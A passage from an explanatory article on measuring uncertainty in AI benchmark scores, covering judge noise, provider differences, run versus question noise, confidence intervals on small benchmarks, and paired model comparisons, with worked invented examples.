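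Many benchmarks can't use such a program because the answer is a report or a conversation, so they use a language model as the judge. The judge generates tokens too, so it can give the same answer different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often repeated judgments changed. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 13.3% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which kept the answers fixed and repeated only the judging, found a much lower rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

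LiveMCPBench tests how well agents use large collections of software tools, and a common implementation uses GPT-4.1-mini as the default judge. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran its 95 tasks 23 times with one model, MiniMax M2.7, and changed nothing between runs. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, three times the largest standard deviation in the SWE-bench Verified experiment.

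Some of that variation comes from the smaller number of tasks, but the judging procedure can also add noise. Each time the judge assesses a task, it writes a new list of points that a good answer must cover, then marks the agent's work against that list. Work that fails against a strict list might have passed against a lenient one. Human experts checked 95 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with 29.

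Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the agent's work and the judging together, so their data cannot separate the two. A rough estimate is still possible. If chance decides each task independently, the standard deviation of a run's score is largest when every task has the same probability of success. For 95 tasks and an average of 69.4%, that ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694\times 0.306}{95}}\approx 4.7\text{ points}.$$

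In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, where a program marked the answers, the standard deviation was typically about 70% of the ceiling for independent tasks. If MiniMax M2.7 varies about as much, its attempts alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Variances of independent sources add, so the judge and anything else that changed between runs would contribute $\sqrt{5.4^2-3.4^2}\approx 4.2$ points, or 60% of the variance. Something besides the judge may well have contributed, because the measured 5.4 points is above the ceiling for independent tasks, though 23 runs are too few to be sure. Having the judge mark one stored set of attempts many times would isolate its contribution.

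Where researchers have separated variation in the models' answers from variation in the judging, the judging mattered less. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of three judges and found that the models' answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the judging. In the five *AgentLens* runs, about 60% of the variance came from whether the agent completed the task in a way that passed formal checks. A judge adds the most variation when it works alone and creates its own criteria.

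Some judges also give consistently higher scores than others, and repeated runs with one judge cannot show this. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. With one judge and one answer per question, these differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores. Changing the judge can shift every score in a table even if the models stay the same.

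### The company that hosts the model

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so that any company can run it and sell access. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high effort through a series of these companies, with 32 runs of AIME 2025 for each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the median scores:

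| Provider | First test | By August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita and others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of models, which probably explains its score. Azure was running an outdated version of its server software that ignored the effort setting, so the model always worked at medium effort. After Microsoft updated the software, the model's score rose by 13 points. The difference in the first table was therefore due to effort, though a reader could easily have attributed it to the quality of the hosting.

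Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found the same fault at Amazon when it accessed gpt-oss-120b through an intermediary: the model scored the same at all three effort levels. Other providers returned empty answers or cut them off earlier than their advertised limits allowed. Some refused requests because of heavy traffic, and in this test Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the request still returned an error after three retries. These problems were more common with newly released models, whose scores people most want to see, than with established ones.

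A year after its first test, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing providers' scores with those of a reference, its own installation of each model. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use, while the reference scored 37%. The GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest output limits scored half as much as the reference or less on a set of difficult science questions. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

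Some changes of setup have no visible effect. Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss at high effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeating a single setup produced similar variation, so Epoch AI could not attribute the range to the prompts or temperatures. These may still have an effect too small to detect with 198 questions.

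### What repeats on the same day miss

Suppose Model A is an open-weight model, and its three runs, all from one afternoon, score 69.8%, 70.0% and 70.2%. If its host ignores the effort setting, as Azure did, all three scores could be too low by the same amount, and their close agreement gives the tester no hint of the fault. Repeating a run shows only the variation from things that change between the repeats:

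| Source of variation | Do same-day repeats capture it? | How to detect the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | |
| Rounding and batch size | Partly, for that day's traffic | Runs on other days |
| Crashes, timeouts, slow pages | Partly, for that day's conditions | Runs on other days |
| Judge's inconsistency | Yes, if it marks every run afresh | |
| Judge's generosity | No | A second judge |
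| Hosting provider | No | A second provider or one's own installation |
| Updates to the provider's servers | No | A later run |
| Version of the harness or benchmark | No | A run with the other version |

The conditions of a test can be unclear even when its runs are spread over several days. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but the hosting services did not record which build of a model answered each request and could change the build at any time.

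Changing the harness can shift a model's score by more than most gaps between leading models. According to Epoch AI, switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Benchmarks change too, sometimes only because the outside software their tasks rely on is updated. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their corrected version, 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged. Comparing one model's score on 2.0 with another's on 2.1 could therefore produce a large gap between equally good models.

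Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which old scores testers can keep. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or resources have changed and testers must rerun their models. If the second changes, they can keep the old attempts but must regrade them. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

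## What an average of three runs removes and what it leaves

More runs reduce the uncertainty from the model's random draws, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A formula that separates the two shows how much a third or a hundredth run can help.

### Where the uncertainty in an average comes from

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions and a model attempts each of them $R$ times, once per run. On question $i$ the model has some probability of success $p_i$. Nobody knows this number exactly, but it is fixed for a given model and setup. An attempt scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. That is 0.25 when success is a coin flip, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The variance of the whole score follows in four steps:

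1. Averaging $R$ independent attempts at one question divides their variance by $R$, which gives $p_i(1-p_i)/R$.
2. Let $w$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over questions. For a typical question, chance then contributes a variance of $w/R$.
3. Questions also differ in difficulty, so a different selection of questions would have had different values of $p_i$. Let $b$ be the variance of $p_i$ between questions. The variances add, which makes $b + w/R$ per question.
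4. Averaging over $N$ independently chosen questions divides this by $N$.

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{b + w/R}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{b + w/R}{N}}.$$

The term with $b$ is question noise and the term with $w$ is run noise. Adding questions shrinks both terms because both are divided by $N$, while adding runs shrinks only the run noise.

Take Model A from the invented table, with its score of 70%, and suppose the benchmark has 200 questions. The model always solves 116 of them and never solves 36. On the remaining 48 it succeeds half the time. Its expected score is (116 + 24)/200, or 70%. Only the 48 uncertain questions contribute to $w$, which is 48/200 × 0.25 = 0.06. For $b$, each group's distance from the average of 0.7 is squared and weighted by the group's share of the questions: 0.58 × 0.3² + 0.24 × 0.2² + 0.18 × 0.7² = 0.15. The formula then gives these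 standard errors, in points:

| Runs | If other questions of the same kind matter | If only these 200 questions matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 0 |

In the middle column, running the test three times instead of once reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.9 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 2.7. Asking 600 different questions once each would require the same number of answers and reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

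$b$ and $w$ always add up to the average success rate times the average failure rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A single run that scores 70% on 200 questions therefore has a standard error of 3.2 points, whatever the split between $b$ and $w$. The split affects only how much extra runs help. If Model A had the same 70% chance of success on every question, $b$ would be zero, and repeating the test would reduce the standard error as much as adding an equal number of new questions.

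### Other questions, or only these

The right-hand column of the table leaves out $b$ and keeps only $w/(RN)$, because a tester who cares only about these 200 questions has no uncertainty about which questions are included. In a single run, the number of successes on the 48 uncertain questions typically differs from its average by about $\sqrt{48 \times 0.25} \approx 3.5$, or 1.7 points.

Both columns are correct, but they apply to different questions. A developer who wants to know whether an update has broken a model can run the old and new versions on the same test and ignore $b$. Someone asking whether the leader of a ranking would still lead if the organisers ran everything again can also ignore $b$. But a claim that Model B is better at programming or mathematics covers problems outside the benchmark, so it should be judged by the middle column. Buyers are usually interested in such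 problems because they want to use the model for their own work.

The middle column also assumes that a benchmark's makers drew its questions independently from some larger population, which is only partly true of real benchmarks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, which derives the same formula, warns that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, according to the task counts in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). If a model that understands Django's code tends to solve many of these together, they carry less information than 231 unrelated tasks would, and the formula underestimates the standard error.

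The formula is approximate, but it fits Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, where standard errors were still 3.5 to 4.5 points after 10 to 12 runs. With 70 tasks and $b = 0.15$, question noise alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15/70}$, or 4.6 points.

### Counting the same question three times

Three runs of 200 questions produce 600 answers, and it is tempting to put all 600 into the usual formula for a percentage:

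$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{600}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

This figure would be correct for 600 different questions, but not for three runs of the same 200. The correct figure is 2.9 points when generalizing to other questions of the same kind and 1.0 point when measuring performance on these 200 alone.

When results are generalized to other questions, pooling understates the uncertainty because a model's three answers to the same question are not independent. If Model A solves a question in the first run, it will probably solve it again. The correlation between two answers to the same question is $b/(b+w)$, which is 0.71 in the example. Pooling therefore makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (R-1) \times 0.71}$, or 1.56 with three runs. For these 200 questions alone, pooling overstates the uncertainty because it counts stable differences in difficulty between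 questions as random variation between runs.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that the mistake gets worse with more runs. They test whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate, using the questions that only one of the two versions solves. Suppose the original model alone solves 12 questions and the cheaper version alone solves 8. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the original would occur 25% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers take a difference seriously when it is below 5%.

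Suppose both models answer so consistently that every further run gives the same results. If the tester treats the runs as independent, five runs give a split of 60 to 40 and a p-value of 0.03, and ten give 120 to 80 and 0.003. The tester can make the p-value as small as desired by adding runs, even though the runs after the first provide no new information about other questions.

Kübler and colleagues propose averaging the runs for each question first and treating the averages as the data. Model A then has 200 averages, each 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{200}$ is the standard error for new questions, about 2.9 points. It already includes both kinds of noise, so there is no need to calculate $b$ and $w$.

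### What unlimited runs would buy

The values of $b$ and $w$ in the example are invented. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured them for real models on programming problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each of 16 models attempted 99 recent problems five times with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge marked all 15,840 programs.

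The table shows their results for five of the models with the more detailed prompt. The interval columns give the full width of a 95% confidence interval, in points. The last column shows how much narrower the interval for new problems could get, at most, with unlimited runs instead of one.

| Model | Score | $b$ | $w$ | Interval, new problems | Interval, pooled | Interval, these 99 problems | Most that runs can narrow it |
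|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.077 | 0.039 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 18.2 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.209 | 0.042 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 18.6 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 2% |

Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one, Gemini 3 Flash. Zhou and colleagues left two of the 16 models out of these summary figures because their settings differed from the rest. For the invented Model A, the limit is 15%, close to the median. Three runs would achieve about two-thirds of that reduction.

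The limit is low because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so only about a fifth of the problems added random variation to its score.

Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for these 99. Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of the models, and the pooled "95%" intervals contained the true success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

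Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it, using the same problems for both. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level, including the pairs within the top three. The three pairs they could separate differed by 6.9 to 8.3 points, while the largest gap among the other 12 was 5.5 points. Even with five runs per model, a benchmark of about 100 problems could therefore separate neighbouring models only when their scores differed by about seven points or more.

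These results come from one benchmark of single programs rather than long agent tasks, sampled at a temperature of 0.3. Many tests sample at 0.6 to 1.0, where answers vary more and $w$ is probably larger. Results were also more consistent because most problems were either clearly within a model's reach or clearly beyond it. A benchmark with more problems of intermediate difficulty would gain more from repetition. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. For that agent, $b$ is about 0.07 and $w$ is 0.16, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 45% compared with a single run.

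Two other details could push the estimates either way. LeetCode's judge can reject a slow program on one submission and accept it on another, which counts as run noise even though the program is the same. The 99 problems are also the most recent ones on the site, not a random sample of programming problems. Zhou and colleagues say that other testers should measure $b$ and $w$ at their own temperature instead of borrowing these figures.

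A single run is enough to calculate the standard error for new questions, since $b + w$ follows from the score, but separating run noise from the rest of that total takes at least two runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, on their benchmark, this separation is the main reason to repeat a test. They find two or three runs enough for a rough estimate.

### Estimating the spread from three runs

Researchers often calculate the "±" figure beside an average from the scores of the individual runs. Suppose Model A's three runs score 69.0%, 70.0% and 71.0%. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The table might then show 70.0 ± 0.6.

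This figure covers only run noise, because all three runs used the same questions. The standard error for new questions is 2.9, about five times as large, so this figure understates the uncertainty about Model A's general ability.

The figure is also unreliable as a measure of run noise. Three scores can lie close together by luck, and often do. If run scores follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores, then $(R-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. With three runs, it lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

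$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7.38}}\; s \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{0.051}}\; s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.52\,s \le \sigma \le 6.3\,s.$$

An observed spread of 1.0 point is compatible with a true spread of half a point or of six points. In the invented example, the true spread is 1.7 points.

A confidence interval for the average has to allow for this. When testers know the standard deviation, or have many runs to estimate it from, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. When the estimate comes from a few runs, Student's t-distribution gives a larger multiplier:

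| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | Standard errors to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 12.71 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 |

With three runs, Model A's interval is 70.0 ± 2.5 points. A multiplier of 1.96 would give ± 1.1, but intervals made that way would contain the true value in only 81% of experiments. Going from three runs to five improves the estimate of the spread more than it improves the average, and the multiplier drops by a third.

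Hu and colleagues provide a good set of real examples. They tested ways to make coding agents cheaper, and first ran each unmodified agent three times to find out how much its score varied by itself. They used two agent programs, Claude Code and the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| Agent and model | Verified, 200 tasks: three runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Pro, 100 tasks: three runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
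|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0, 75.5, 75.5 | 0.87 | 55, 56, 52 | 2.08 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0, 71.5, 74.0 | 1.32 | 55, 49, 52 | 3.00 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 78.0, 71.5, 76.0 | 3.33 | 60, 64, 56 | 4.00 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.0, 70.5, 66.0 | 2.93 | 47, 41, 47 | 3.46 |

Three runs are too few to show that Claude Code is steadier than Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3, although its scores varied much less. The smallest standard deviation in the table, 0.87 points, is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5, and the largest, 4.00, with one from 2.1 to 25. Two estimates from three runs each differ significantly only if one is more than six times the other. Here the largest is 4.6 times the smallest, and a large ratio is more likely to arise by chance when comparing the extremes of eight estimates.

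Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs is typically off by about 52%. Their own repeated runs support this. They tested four versions of Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen-3.5 Plus, one unmodified and three with different cost-saving measures, and ran each version three times on the 200 Verified tasks. The standard deviations were 2.93, 2.25, 3.51 and 0.50 points. The measures could have changed the noise somewhat, but chance alone can easily produce differences this large.

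This matters for the rule used to decide whether a change in score is real. A change counts as robust if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, but that multiplier assumes the standard deviation is known. When the standard deviation is estimated from three runs, the matching multiplier is 2.92. For a single modified run of Claude Code on the Verified tasks, this would raise the change needed to count as robust from 1.65 points to 2.9.

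The eight estimates are more useful together than individually. Averaging the squared standard deviations in each column gives a typical standard deviation of 2.4 points on 200 tasks and 3.2 on 100. According to the formula, halving the number of tasks should increase run noise by a factor of 1.41, and here the factor is 1.36. Both standard deviations imply a $w$ of between 0.10 and 0.11, nearly twice that of Model A. If Model A were as variable as these agents, its $b$ would be about 0.10, and its interval for new questions would narrow by 19% with three runs and by roughly 31% with unlimited runs. Extra runs therefore seem to narrow the interval more on agent tasks than on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, but agent runs are also more expensive.

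Mini-SWE-Agent's scores moved this much at temperature 0, which counts against Zhou and colleagues' remark that $w$ approaches zero as the temperature does.

A tester with three runs can do much better than this by looking at individual questions. Zhou and colleagues estimate $w$ without bias by averaging $\frac{R}{R-1}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ over the questions, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of successful attempts at question $i$. With three runs, this expression is 1/3 for any question with mixed results and 0 for the others, so the estimate of $w$ is a third of the share of questions with mixed results. Three runs of Model A would typically give mixed results on about 36 of the 200 questions, give or take three. The estimate of $w$ would then fall between about 0.055 and 0.065, and the estimated standard error of the average would be within about 4% of its true value of 1.0 point.

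The method assumes that chance affects each question independently. If a slow server spoils a whole batch of tasks in one run, the run scores will vary more than estimated, and only comparing those scores can reveal this. Readers of a published table usually can't apply the method, because the table gives at most three totals and not the results for each question.

### Thirty questions

Everything above is worse on a small benchmark. On one with 30 questions, like AIME, Model A's values of $b$ and $w$ would give these standard errors, in points:

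| Runs | Other questions, 200 asked | Other questions, 30 asked | Only these 200 | Only these 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |

To measure run noise, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran each of nine small open models with 20 random seeds on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier contest of 40 questions) and the 500 problems of MATH500. Scores varied between seeds by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. In a later comparison of more models, the standard deviation was mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024, with ten seeds per model, and mostly below 2 points on MATH500, with three. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks as small as AIME.

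Few of the papers checked followed a common standard. Some reported AIME scores from a single run and others from 64. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a training method for reasoning models, concludes that a three-point gain from a single AIME run "is usually noise".

Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. The Open-RS models were further trained from a small DeepSeek model, with reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks. Over ten seeds on AIME 2024, DeepSeek's original averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points. DeepScaleR, trained from the same original, averaged 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors, and it improved by about as much on AIME 2025.

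Averaging over ten seeds reduces run noise, but it cannot show whether a gain carries over to other questions. LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the original. The difference is over six standard errors, too large to reasonably attribute to the choice of seeds. On AIME 2025, however, LIMR averaged 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as overfitting, meaning that the training suited the model to the older problems rather than to mathematics in general. The 2025 questions were also harder for both models, which leaves less room for a difference to appear. Under either explanation, a confidence interval based on the ten seeds from 2024 would have made a reader far too confident about 2025.

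The usual way of calculating an interval is also unreliable on small benchmarks. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of independent results follows a normal distribution more closely as their number grows. Thirty or fewer right-or-wrong answers may not be enough, especially when a model gets nearly all of them right. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated these intervals from each model's first attempt at the 15 questions of one of the two 2025 AIME papers. Some intervals had no width, and others extended above 100% or below zero.

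Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is compatible with the observed score $\hat p$ in the following sense:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The difference from the usual method is that the standard error depends on $p$ and not on $\hat p$. A perfect score therefore doesn't imply perfect certainty, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% could easily get 15 out of 15. The other replacement is Bayesian. It begins by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, updates this with the observed answers, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting probability. For a single run of 15 questions, the three methods give:

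| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 79% to 100% |
| 14 of 15 | 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% | 70% to 98% |

The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same problem. It draws many new sets of 15 answers from the 15 observed ones, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies across them. If all 15 observed answers are correct, every new set is all correct too, so the interval again has no width.

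In simulations with known true accuracies, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for 100 questions. An interval that is right 92.5% of the time is still useful, and pooling repeated runs causes far larger errors. The criticism is fair with 15 or 30 questions and scores close to 100%, and the better methods take only a line or two of code.

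Neither replacement corrects the pooling mistake, though, because both formulas assume that every answer is independent. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled Wilson intervals, calculated from 495 answers to 99 problems, were half as wide as they should be.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested methods for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about the same text. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success probability had the right coverage at every size they tried. The same model should suit repeated runs on a small benchmark, with the attempts at each question forming a group. Three runs of AIME would then count as 30 groups of three answers rather than 90 independent answers.

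## Deciding whether a gap between two models is real

The standard errors so far are each for one model's score. To judge whether Model B's lead of 73% to 70% is real, a reader needs the standard error of the gap. That standard error is much smaller if the tester compares the models question by question instead of comparing only their averages.

### Comparing the two averages

Suppose a tester ran both models three times on the same 200 questions. Model A's standard error for new questions is then 2.9 points. Model B's question noise and run noise are nearly the same as A's, so $b = 0.15$ and $w = 0.06$ can serve for both. This shortcut changes the results below by no more than a tenth of a point. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add:

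$$\text{SE of the gap} = \sqrt{2.9^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −5 to +11 points. Two equally good models would differ by three points or more in 47% of such experiments.

This unpaired test is the right one when the models answered different questions, and the only one a reader can use with just the two averages. Here it overstates the uncertainty because both models answered the same questions. Much of each model's 2.9 points accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark contains, but an unusually easy set would raise both scores and leave the gap almost unchanged.

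### Comparing question by question

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models faced the same questions:

1. For each question, average each model's runs and subtract. If B solved a question in three runs out of three and A in two, the difference is 1/3.
2. Average the 200 differences. The result is still three points.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the 200 differences by $\sqrt{200}$ to get the standard error of the gap.

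The tester needs no other figures. The formula behind the procedure explains why the standard error shrinks. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across questions, between A's probability of success and B's. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so question noise contributes $b + b - 2\rho b$. Run noise does not cancel, because each model makes its own random draws, and it contributes $w/R$ for each model. With $N$ questions,

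$$\text{SE of the gap} = \sqrt{\frac{2b(1-\rho) + 2w/R}{N}}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. One way to get roughly this value is for A and B to have the same chance of success on 152 of the 200 questions. On 30 others, B's chance is 50 percentage points higher, and on the remaining 18, A's is. B then expects to solve (30 − 18) × 0.5 = 6 more questions than A, which is the three-point gap. The standard errors, in points, are:

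| Runs per model | Unpaired, new questions | Paired, new questions | Paired, only these 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0 |

A paired comparison with one run is more precise than an unpaired one with unlimited runs, and it requires no extra testing if the tester has kept each question's result.

With one run per model, the calculation reduces to counting the questions that only one model solved, as Kübler and colleagues do. In the example, there would typically be about 36 such questions. If B alone solved 21 and A alone solved 15, B leads by six questions. The standard error of that lead is about $\sqrt{36}$, also six questions, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

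### Unresolved for new questions, resolved for these

With three runs per model, the 95% interval for B's lead on new questions runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. It includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant. For these 200 questions alone, the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the lead is significant.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different quantities. B leads on this benchmark because 30 questions favour B and 18 favour A. More runs make that split more certain, but they cannot show that other questions would split the same way. If questions favouring A and questions favouring B were equally common in general, a sample of 48 would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

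A tester could therefore say that B would probably win again if someone repeated the benchmark, but not yet that B is better at this type of problem. Even unlimited runs on the same 200 questions would leave an interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. Asking 600 questions once each takes as many answers as asking 200 questions three times, and would lower the standard error to 1.7 points, the same as unlimited runs on the original 200.

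The same thing happens with real data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalysed 15 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a distinct rank. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses. When they treated the prompt wordings as the sample instead, the ranks remained clear, so for these models the choice of subjects mattered more than the choice of wording.

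### What pairing and averaging gain in practice

The usual reference for these methods is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic. It recommends comparing models question by question, and averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question before calculating the standard error.

Miller also recommends treating related questions as a group, or cluster. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller did this with an Anthropic model's results, the standard error on DROP tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. In a paired comparison, the tester applies the same correction to the differences between the two models' scores on each question.

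Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, which can backfire. Suppose a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always picks its likelier answer, so its chance of success on each question becomes 0 or 1. The run noise disappears, but $b$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as uncertain as before, and averaging several runs no longer reduces that uncertainty.

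Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. For the median pair, an unpaired test would need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test to detect the same gap. The ratio is similar for the invented models with one run, $(4.6/3.0)^2 \approx 2.3$.

Miller had no measurements of how much averaging helps a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplied them, from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. In most settings, the run noise in a paired comparison was larger than the question noise, so averaging runs could remove more than half of the variance. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for two typical models that solve about half of the problems:

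| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter. Using both lowers it by two-thirds or more, because each removes a different part of the noise.

Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who have no per-question results. With one run per model, the paired standard error of the gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

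$$\text{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For Model A, this gives 3.2 points, close to the 3.0 in the table. Wang's explanation is that similar models tend to fail the same questions, so most of the question noise cancels. If the chances of success vary across questions as Wang's data suggest, run noise makes up half of $p(1-p)$ for each model, so the two models' run noise adds up to $p(1-p)$. For single runs on 500 questions with scores near 70%, a reader can therefore calculate a standard error of 2 points and be suspicious of gaps under 4 points. The rule fails for some benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests on which models mostly guess, and it doesn't account for related questions.

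### More runs or more questions

Wang's result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. But that figure is for a single model's score. In a comparison, pairing cuts the question noise from $2b$ to $2b(1-\rho)$ and leaves the run noise at $2w$. Run noise is then the larger part whenever

$$w > b(1-\rho), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho > 1 - \frac{w}{b}.$$

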